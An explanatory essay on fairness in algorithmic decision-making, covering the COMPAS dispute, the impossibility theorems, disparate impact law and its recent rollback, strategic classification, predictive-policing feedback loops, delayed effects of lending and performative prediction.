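In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate is 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, and 0.85 because its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that removing the gap while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups would require the tool to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 48% of white ones.

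Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates, and a tool has the same PPV (above 0 and below 1) and the same FNR (below 1) in both, its false positive rates must differ. This is a narrower result than the "impossibility of fairness" it is known for, because a designer can still equalise any two of the three measures. In the example above, the tool could miss 20% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else in both groups. A flag would be right 89% of the time in group 1 and 67% of the time in group 2. Chouldechova thinks this may be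 the best option in some cases, and found that even a small difference in reliability gives designers a wide choice of error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend.
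- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group.

Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend, and y the average score of people who will. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives

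x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If y is 0.6, then x is 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.1 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. The two balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. With different base rates, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

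The result holds for scores from any source. A court that replaced COMPAS with a panel of judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly avoid recommending one condition over another, and they do not say whether any particular tool is fair.

Both theorems also concern the recorded outcome, which in Broward County is arrest, not crime. Chouldechova notes that, in the latest national figures at the time, the police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, the groups' real base rates could be closer than the recorded ones, or even equal. If they were equal, the theorems would not rule out equal treatment measured by actual crime, but no court has data on that.

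### Choosing between definitions

Choosing between the measures requires considering how mistakes affect people. Selbst and colleagues compare a court with an employer that screens résumés. If the screen passes an unsuitable candidate, the employer conducts an unnecessary interview, but if it rejects a good one, that person loses the chance at the job. An employer might therefore care most about wrongful rejections, while a court might care most about wrongful flags, which can keep people in jail.

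Chouldechova worked out the harm for a simple sentencing rule under which people with a flag get the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants exceeds that for white defendants by

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero or ten months, this comes to about two months. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. In that case, the same gap would mean that more Black defendants received support they did not need. The choice of metric therefore has to be based on how the policy uses the scores.

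Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, find the impossibility results unsurprising because people outside mathematics hold incompatible ideas of fairness all the time and use different ones in different situations. This is true, but it understates what the theorems added. Before 2016, a court could reasonably have asked a vendor for both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, without realising that it had to choose between them.

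### Procedure: the four-fifths rule

Even the most suitable metric leaves a difficulty, because the law and most people's sense of fairness also depend on how someone made the decision. American employment law is a good example because fair-ML researchers turned part of it into a formula.

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests. These include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate, regulators generally take this as evidence of an adverse effect. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.70 and fails. The 2015 method that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian helped develop uses this ratio, under the name "disparate impact", to measure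 bias.

In law, disparate impact means much more than a ratio. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, which disadvantaged Black workers and had no significant relation to how well people did the job. The Court held that this could be illegal even without any intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the idea into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, lays out the three steps of a case:

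1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

The ratio is evidence for the first step only. Four invented employers show how little it settles, at least on the traditional reading of the law:

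| Practice | Ratio | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse requires a high school diploma, although people without one do the work equally well. | 0.70 | Illegal |
| A bus company requires a driving test, and nobody can suggest a better one. | 0.70 | Legal |
| A bus company refuses to replace its driving test with an equally good one that has a ratio of 0.95. | 0.70 | Illegal |
| A manager rejects a qualified applicant because of race, then hires someone else of the same race. | 1.00 | Illegal |

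An employer can even break the law by reacting to the number alone. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. A program that adjusted scores whenever the ratio fell below 0.8 would make a similar decision without checking whether the test was any good.

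### Context: which distinctions are wrong

Employers, schools and courts constantly treat people differently, and most of the time nobody objects. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people usually use "discrimination" to mean wrongful discrimination, and that we can tell which distinctions are wrong only from the cultural context.

For example, a school could seat pupils with surnames from A to M on the left of a hall and the rest on the right. Another could seat Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right. If the seats are equally good, both schools pass any test that compares what the two groups receive. The second arrangement is still wrong, because of what racial segregation has meant in places like the United States. A fairness metric takes each person's group as an input, but the calculation is the same whether people are grouped by race or by initial.

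The sociologist and legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that recognising discrimination requires cultural knowledge of the categories by which a society ranks people, and a moral criticism of how those categories work. Her argument affects whether an analyst of COMPAS should compare Black and white defendants with the same number of prior arrests. If heavier policing is part of how a society treats Black people, adjusting for arrests removes some of the discrimination the analyst set out to measure. Statistical software can run the comparison with or without the adjustment, so the analyst's choice depends on a view about policing.

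American law also treats some protected traits differently from others. In narrow circumstances, an employer can lawfully require a worker of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but never of a particular race. A fairness metric that treats every trait the same way leaves out this difference.

### Contestability: the law changes under the software

Finally, Selbst and colleagues object that fairness is politically contested, and that people in a free society need to be able to change their minds about it. Writing one definition into software means taking a side, often without any public process. Events in the United States since 2025 have been an unusually clear test of this claim.

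On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. Its stated policy is to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). The order required federal agencies to give enforcement low priority and the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), Trump also revoked presidential approval of rules on disparate impact under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, and told the attorney general to start repealing or amending them.

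The effects accumulated over the next year and a half:

- The Justice Department published a rule rescinding parts of its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.
- On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional.
- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was dropping its disparate impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
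- The Federal Trade Commission gave up bringing discrimination cases on this basis in August, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported.
- In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably those of 1978.

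The two sides disagree about what equality requires. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that liability without intent pushes organisations to balance their results by race, which violates the guarantee of equal treatment. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, replies in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows considers the law one of the few existing protections against AI systems that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

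The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion kept the three steps but changed what they require. Employers now have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that common requirements, including high school diplomas, are related to the job. The hypothetical warehouse would therefore start with a presumption in its favour, although its ratio is still 0.70.

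The change is more awkward for an employer whose software adjusts its selections until the ratio reaches 0.8. Under the older reading, this looked like a sensible precaution, though *Ricci* already made it risky. According to the opinion, even a change that does not mention race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so the adjustment could become evidence against the employer. But the opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and it does not end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that removed the adjustment could face a disparate impact suit from a rejected applicant, while one that kept it could face an intentional discrimination case.

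A programmer can change a threshold in a minute, while changing a statute takes years. But someone first has to know that the threshold exists, that it encodes a legal judgement, and that the judgement is now in dispute. An employer that bought a tool labelled "fair" may know none of this.

### How a formula can make a problem look solved

To explain how one definition comes to dominate, Selbst and colleagues turn to the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how technologies such as the bicycle took their familiar form. Their account has three main ideas:

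- Interpretive flexibility is the early period in which people disagree about what a technology is for and what would count as success. Some young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while other people thought it was dangerous.
- Relevant social groups are the groups whose view of the problem influences the design.
- Closure is the point at which these groups regard the problem as solved and stop looking for alternatives.

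Closure can happen without a good solution. People may declare the problem solved, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure, or redefine the problem to fit a solution they already have. For example, inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a remedy for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. The cyclists accepted the tyre after it turned out to be faster.

In the COMPAS dispute, the relevant groups include judges, who need reliable scores; defendants, who need to avoid being wrongly flagged; and Northpointe, which wanted to sell a product that courts would accept as fair. If courts define fairness as predictive parity, that solves Northpointe's problem but not the defendants'. Selbst and colleagues worry that fair-ML researchers could accidentally bring about this kind of closure, because companies and other researchers can reach them more easily than defendants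 can.

This 2019 warning has come only partly true, since no single metric has become standard. But Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, found signs that many software engineers assume a metric is what they need. All 45 of the software engineering literature reviews they examined define fairness by how a system distributes its results, and 19 describe it as a formal property of the software. Valença and de Souza Santos report the justification that algorithms "speak mathematics", which is almost exactly the phrase Selbst and colleagues used for the habit they were criticising. However, 19 of the 45 reviews also define fairness partly by how people make decisions, so engineers have not ignored procedure altogether.

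### The case for formulas

Few defenders of formal methods believe that a formula fully captures fairness. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" in the paper that proved the COMPAS result. The stronger defence of formal methods is that formulas help people argue about fairness.

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues, describes four ways computing can support social change without solving the underlying problem. Computing can help measure a problem, as when researchers compare a tool's errors across groups. It can force people to state a goal explicitly, which exposes their choices to criticism. It can show what technology cannot do. And it can draw new attention to an old injustice, as the publicity about COMPAS did for bail and sentencing. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the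 paper, had also worked on the impossibility theorem.

The second of these roles is the most direct reply to Selbst and colleagues. A judge who relies on instinct also weighs wrongful detention against wrongful release, but nobody can inspect the weights. A court that has to write down a threshold gives defence lawyers something to challenge. The impossibility theorems fit the third role, because they are formal results that show the limits of formal definitions. This defence works best when the choices are public, because nobody outside the company can inspect a label, threshold or metric that a vendor keeps secret.

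Formal methods can also help in legal cases. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research by Emily Black and colleagues (2024) showing that a prediction problem almost always has many equally accurate models. Some of these may cause less disparity than the employer's model, and a worker has to prove that such an alternative exists in the third step of a disparate impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel insists on evidence that the alternative is equally effective, so a systematic search for such models could become more valuable to plaintiffs.

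Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues support using mathematics to design fair decision rules, but they criticize the usual fairness metrics. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), they argued that meeting common definitions of fairness in bail decisions would, in theory, sacrifice some public safety. Their expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that enforcing popular definitions in college admissions can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than a college could get by pursuing diversity and preparation directly. They conclude that designers should judge a decision rule by its consequences, as they would any other policy.

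*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programme with $6,000 to spend on rides to court. A ride costs $10 for people in one group, who live near the court, and $30 for people in another, who live further away. Each ride has a one in five chance of preventing a missed hearing.

| Rule | Rides for the near group | Rides for the far group | Missed hearings prevented |
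|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the same on each group | 300 | 100 | 80 |
| Give each group the same number of rides | 150 | 150 | 60 |
| Prevent as many missed hearings as possible | 600 | 0 | 120 |

Both equality rules leave more people facing arrest for missing court than the last rule does, but the last rule gives the far group nothing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking the people affected how they would balance these results, then designing the programme to match. This approach largely avoids the first of Selbst and colleagues' problems because it uses mathematics to show the consequences of each option and leaves the choice to people.

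It is less successful with the second. The designer still decides which consequences to count, and can easily count the wrong ones. When "public safety" is defined as fewer arrests, for example, the calculation has the same faults as the arrest data. Cooper and Abrams also object to the language of trade-offs. Researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" and seldom about the cost of accuracy, as if only fairness needed a justification. And consequences alone do not explain why it is wrong for a manager to reject an applicant because of race and then hire someone else of the same race, since the number of people hired from each group is unchanged.

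### Substantive fairness

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green accepts the impossibility theorems but argues that they seem so restrictive because researchers examine a single decision in isolation. This approach takes the groups' different base rates and the penalty for being flagged as given, so the designer can only choose which group bears which mistakes. Green calls it formal fairness. His alternative, substantive fairness, starts with why the groups differ and why the decision does so much harm.

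These questions suggest two kinds of reform. One reduces the inequality that produces different base rates, for example by changing how the police patrol or by helping people with housing and work. The other lowers the stakes of the decision. If people who are flagged get a text message and a free ride instead of a jail cell, false positive rates of 45% in one group and 23% in another waste only a little money. An algorithm may still be useful in either reform, for example to find the people who need a ride.

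Green's title is slightly overstated, since the theorems remain true after such reforms, but the reforms make the conflict matter less. In Chouldechova's formula for the difference in penalties, a designer can try to shrink the gap between the false positive rates. A legislature can instead shrink the gap between the maximum and minimum penalty, which reduces the harm without any conflict between metrics.

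These reforms take time, and a judge with hearings tomorrow still needs some threshold. They also depend on a disputed idea of equality. Green wants institutions to reduce inequality between groups, while Trump promises "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" in his order (Federal Register, 2025). A public agency that adopted substantive fairness would have to defend it politically, just as it would a metric.

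## The ripple effect trap: how people and institutions respond

Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they fail to work out how a tool will change the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. For example, a court can choose a definition of fairness that suits it and still get unfair results, because the designers fitted the model to records from before the tool existed, and people behave differently once it is in use.

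COMPAS relies partly on a questionnaire. Selbst and colleagues point out that some defendants will probably lie, because some questions have an obviously safer answer, such as how many of their friends the police have arrested. If the designers assumed honest answers, the tool will underestimate the risk of people who lie, and honest defendants will look worse by comparison. Judges adapt too, as Kentucky's seem to have done when a recommendation gave them some protection from blame.

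### People adapt to being scored

In 2007, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder published a study of how American law schools respond to rankings. They used the term reactivity for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. If a ranking counts how many graduates have jobs, for instance, a school can improve its position by teaching better, but also by hiring its own graduates for a few months.

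People do the same with software. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, an institution announces its rule, and each person then decides whether a better result is worth the effort or money needed to change their record. If changing a record is equally hard for everyone, the institution can work out how much people will inflate their scores and raise its cut-off to match. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) showed that this correction fails when adapting is harder for one group than another.

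Suppose a college wants applicants whose true score is at least 60 out of 100. Coaching raises applicants' test scores without making them better prepared. All applicants would spend up to the same amount on coaching to get a place, but that amount buys up to 20 extra points for those in group A and up to 10 for those in group B. The college must use the same cut-off for everyone.

| Cut-off | Lowest true score admitted, group A | Lowest true score admitted, group B | Mistakes |
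|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Admits unqualified people in group A |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Admits unqualified people in group A and rejects qualified people in group B |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Rejects qualified people in group B |

No cut-off is right for both groups, and every mistake in the table favours group A. A cut-off below 70 or above 80 would only add mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever adapting is at least as hard for group B as for group A and group B's true standard is no higher than group A's.

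Helping group B with the cost is an obvious remedy that can backfire. Suppose the college starts with a cut-off of 70, because it most wants to avoid rejecting good applicants, and then pays a third of group B's coaching costs. Applicants in group B can now afford 15 extra points, so the college can raise the cut-off to 75 and still admit everyone in group B with a true score of 60. The higher cut-off keeps out some unqualified people in group A. But the same people in group B get in as before, and many of them pay more. Someone with a true score of 70 used to need no coaching and now has to buy five points, for a third of what the place is worth. The college makes fewer mistakes, but group A is worse off and nobody in group B gains. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but this doesn't mean that subsidies usually work this way.

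*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which rejected people can really improve or merely look better. Subsidising real improvement lowers the cost to both groups and narrows the gap between them. However, that result assumes that the information the decision-maker reveals to applicants stays fixed. In the college example, the harm comes from the college's response to the subsidy.

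Milli and colleagues measure what qualified people have to pay. They define the social burden of a rule as

E[lowest cost of being accepted | Y = 1],

where Y = 1 means that the person really is qualified. They prove that if an institution becomes more accurate by raising its cut-off to guard against gaming, the social burden rises. If each change costs group B κ times as much as group A, and qualified people in the two groups start out alike, the difference between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden on group A. In the college example κ is 2, so group B's burden is always twice group A's, and the difference grows as the cut-off rises.

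Milli and colleagues also applied their measure to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off increased the burden on Black borrowers more. The scores and repayments were real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a score by one point. They also cite a measured effect from a policy that involves no software. Some universities let both men and women pause the tenure deadline when they have a child, and the gap between the shares of men and women who received tenure grew. The suggested reason is that the men got more research done during the pause.

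Adaptation can also be useful. If a lender rewards people for paying their bills on time, some will start paying on time and be better off whether or not they get the loan. A designer can therefore prefer features that people improve by doing something worthwhile.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

A system can distort its data even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose an east and a west district each have one crime a day, and police records start with 10 crimes in the east and 9 in the west. Each morning, software sends the department's only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol records that day's crime. After 30 days the counts are 40 and 9, although 30 crimes took place in each district. The east's share of the records has risen from 53% to 82%. If the west had started with 10 records and the east with 9, the west would have ended with 40. The software's forecasts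 seem correct because the patrol finds a crime every time it follows them.

This is a version of the selective labels problem in which the gap in the data grows as the system is used. Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined it with real police data in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used drug crime records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold software for choosing where to patrol. To estimate where drug crime really happened, they combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

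Lum and Isaac then calculated where the algorithm would have sent police on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This result involved no feedback, only the algorithm repeating a pattern in old records. To add feedback, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm's predictions then became steadily more concentrated in the places it had already picked.

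The Oakland police turned the software down, according to Motherboard, so nobody used it this way there. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was useful for the test because health surveys provide a second source of data, and that the feedback result does not depend on knowing where people use drugs. This is right, but the result does depend on the 20% figure, which nobody had measured.

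In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled patrol decisions as draws from an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, red for the east and black for the west. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the patrol to the district matching its colour. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The chance of visiting a district is therefore proportional to its recorded crimes, which is less extreme than always sending the patrol to the district with more of them.

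With equal crime rates and starting counts of 10 and 9, the east's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value rather than climbing to 100%. That value follows a Beta(10, 9) distribution, with an average of 53% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It depends only on the starting records and early luck, so the department never learns that the districts have the same crime rate.

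When the rates are unequal, the share of the district with the higher rate approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the east and an 11% chance in the west. Ignoring random variation, the west's count grows roughly as the east's count to the power 1.1. If each district starts with 10 records, the west would hold 90% of the records only after the east had about 35 billion. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a real city with such similar districts. The imbalance grows faster when crime rates differ more, when the department always patrols the district with the higher count, or when the software discards old records, as PredPol's does.

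Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing because they arrive whether or not a patrol is there. Ensign and colleagues compared two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should receive 57% of patrols. If the data contain only crimes that patrols discover, the first district ends up with all the patrols. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives it 60%. This assumes residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which is doubtful. In simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, the loop persisted even with many reported crimes.

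The same researchers propose correcting the data by keeping each record of a crime found on patrol with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Suppose both districts have one crime a day and the patrol spends 90 days out of 100 in the east. It finds 90 crimes there and 10 in the west. Keeping 10% of the eastern records and 90% of the western ones leaves 9 from each. The correction worked in their simulations, but it needs some patrols in both districts, because a department that patrols only the east has no western records to keep.

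The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, recorded crime in the patrolled district may fall while residents of the other district keep reporting crimes, and the software will send the patrol back and forth. Determining which effect is stronger requires evidence from outside the model. The Markup (2021) reported that few independent empirical reviews of such software existed because the companies had not released their raw data.

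### Loans that change the borrowers

A decision can also change the people it is about. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what this means for a fairness constraint that requires a bank to lend more to a disadvantaged group.

In their model, people with credit score x repay with probability ρ(x). In the simulations, repaying adds 75 points to the score and defaulting takes away 150, so the expected change for a borrower is

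Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)).

In this example, a borrower gains from a loan on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank usually needs better odds, because a default can cost it the whole loan while a repayment earns it only the interest. If a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns, it makes money on average only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. People with a chance between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but the bank won't offer them one.

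The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people who receive a loan. Suppose a group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

| Share of the group with a loan | Change in average score | Compared with a bank that only maximises profit |
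|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | This is the profit-maximising rate |
| 50% | +12.75 | Largest gain |
| 56% | +10.5 | No difference |
| 70% | +5.25 | Smaller gain |
| 84% | 0 | No gain |
| 90% | −2.25 | Average score falls |

Statistical parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. If one group is much larger, the bank will hardly change its lending to that group, so the smaller group's rate rises to about the same level. The effect on the smaller group therefore depends on the larger group's rate. At 50%, the constraint helps the smaller group. At 56%, it leaves the smaller group's average score unchanged, and at 90% it does harm, because people receive loans they are unlikely to repay.

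Liu and colleagues prove that all three results can occur under both statistical parity and equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. In this model, a bank without a fairness constraint never lowers the group's average score, but only because Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is more cautious than its borrowers need it to be, which might not be true of a lender that profits from late fees.

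They also ran the model on the same 2003 credit scores that Milli and colleagues used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and neither constraint lowered that average. The score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumptions, and they did not follow any actual borrowers.

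The model covers one round of lending and leaves out the harm of being denied a needed loan. It also assumes at first that the bank knows people's true scores. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank systematically underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, fairness constraints help in more situations, because the bank was already lending that group too little.

They suggest a more direct approach: the bank maximises the group's average gain, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 50% of the group if the limit allowed it. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm that lets the user limit the chance of producing a model with a harmful delayed effect. Both approaches need a good estimate of how a decision affects people later, but most training datasets contain no information about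 these effects.

### Power and values inside the organisation

People in an organisation may also use a new tool to gain influence over one another. The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term "reinforcement politics" for groups using a technology to strengthen a position they already hold. Managers who buy software to monitor their staff are a typical case.

The sociologist Stephen Barley observed something similar in the 1980s, when two hospitals introduced identical CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and they began to dispute who could run the scanner and who could interpret its images. The two departments ended up organised differently. A trial in one workplace may therefore be a poor guide for designers to what the same machine will do in another.

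Selbst and colleagues expect a risk score to cause similar arguments among judges, court clerks and technical experts. A new government could also use a tool against its original purpose. For example, Kentucky's legislature could keep the software but lower the cut-off for recommending release from 14 points to 4, so that it would support detaining many more people.

A tool may also change what an organisation tries to achieve. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons criminal law gives for punishment: prevention, incapacitation (keeping dangerous people away from others), rehabilitation, deterrence, education, retribution and restoration. Judges have to balance these at sentencing. A risk assessment gives a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to offend again, which is mainly relevant to incapacitation. If a defendant has a high score but would probably do well in drug treatment,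 the judge sees a precise figure for the risk and perhaps one sentence in a report about the treatment.

Selbst and colleagues present this shift as a possibility but do not measure it. A risk score need not make sentencing harsher, since Virginia's tool was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. But the tool still selected people for being low-risk, so someone with a higher score and good prospects of reform would not have qualified. Researchers could test for the shift by comparing the reasons judges give for their sentences before and after a court adopts a tool. A court could add a second score for the likely benefit of treatment, though it is hard to see how anyone would score retribution.

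### Performative prediction

Computer scientists now have a general theory for models that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, took the name from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something, such as "I apologise". They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever the model. Here, the error that matters is the performative risk, the model's average loss ℓ on the data that it brings about:

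PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Two kinds of model are of interest:

- A stable model has the lowest loss, among all models, on the data that result from its own use. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged on the data that result from its own use.

A numerical example, adapted from one about a biased coin in the same paper, shows the difference more clearly. A lender charges more interest to people it expects to miss a payment, which makes them more likely to miss one. Its borrowers fall into two groups of equal size. If it predicted a 50% chance of a missed payment for everyone, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 would miss one. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction moves away from 50%, the real rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

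| Model | Predicted, groups 1 and 2 | Actual, groups 1 and 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 0.250 |
| First trained model | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

If the lender keeps retraining, its prediction for group 1 goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. The predictions are then exactly right for both groups, so the model passes a calibration test. But the gap between the groups is now 50 points, up from 40 when the lender treated everyone alike, and the lender's own interest rates caused the increase. The optimal model widens the gap to 53 points, because pushing people towards one outcome makes them easier to predict. Neither definition includes the effect on borrowers unless someone adds it to the loss function.

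Retraining settles down in this example because each change in the predictions causes a much smaller change in the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version with two main conditions. The loss has to be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The data must also not react too strongly to the model, which they express as

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

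where W₁ is a measure of the distance between two distributions and ε has to be small enough. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes congested. An app that retrained on the congestion could send everyone to the other road, and then back again.

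The patrol example shows that a stable model can be badly wrong. Suppose the department retrains only on new records. If its model predicts crime only in the east, the department will send every patrol there, all the new records will come from the east, and retraining will return the same model. A model that predicts crime only in the west is just as stable. Both are wrong, since the districts have equal crime.

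Under conditions similar to those for convergence, stable and optimal models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in other cases a stable model can be far from optimal. Stability is much easier to check than optimality. An institution can retrain its model once and see whether it changes, but to prove that the model is optimal it would have to know how people would respond to every alternative. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory by giving conditions under which retraining still converges when some outcomes are missing.

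The theory covers the earlier examples. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) classes delayed impact as a case of performative prediction, and strategic classification is another. The theory also covers effects that people want. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, many of those pupils will graduate, and a district that judged the system by its accuracy would count their graduations as prediction errors.

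### Assumed responses and observed ones

Most of the numerical evidence about ripple effects comes from theory or simulation. Several studies start from real data, such as Oakland's crime records or American credit scores, but assume how people or institutions respond. The test in *Performative Prediction* also combined a real dataset with a modelled response. These studies show that a harmful response is possible and what it would depend on, but not how often it happens.

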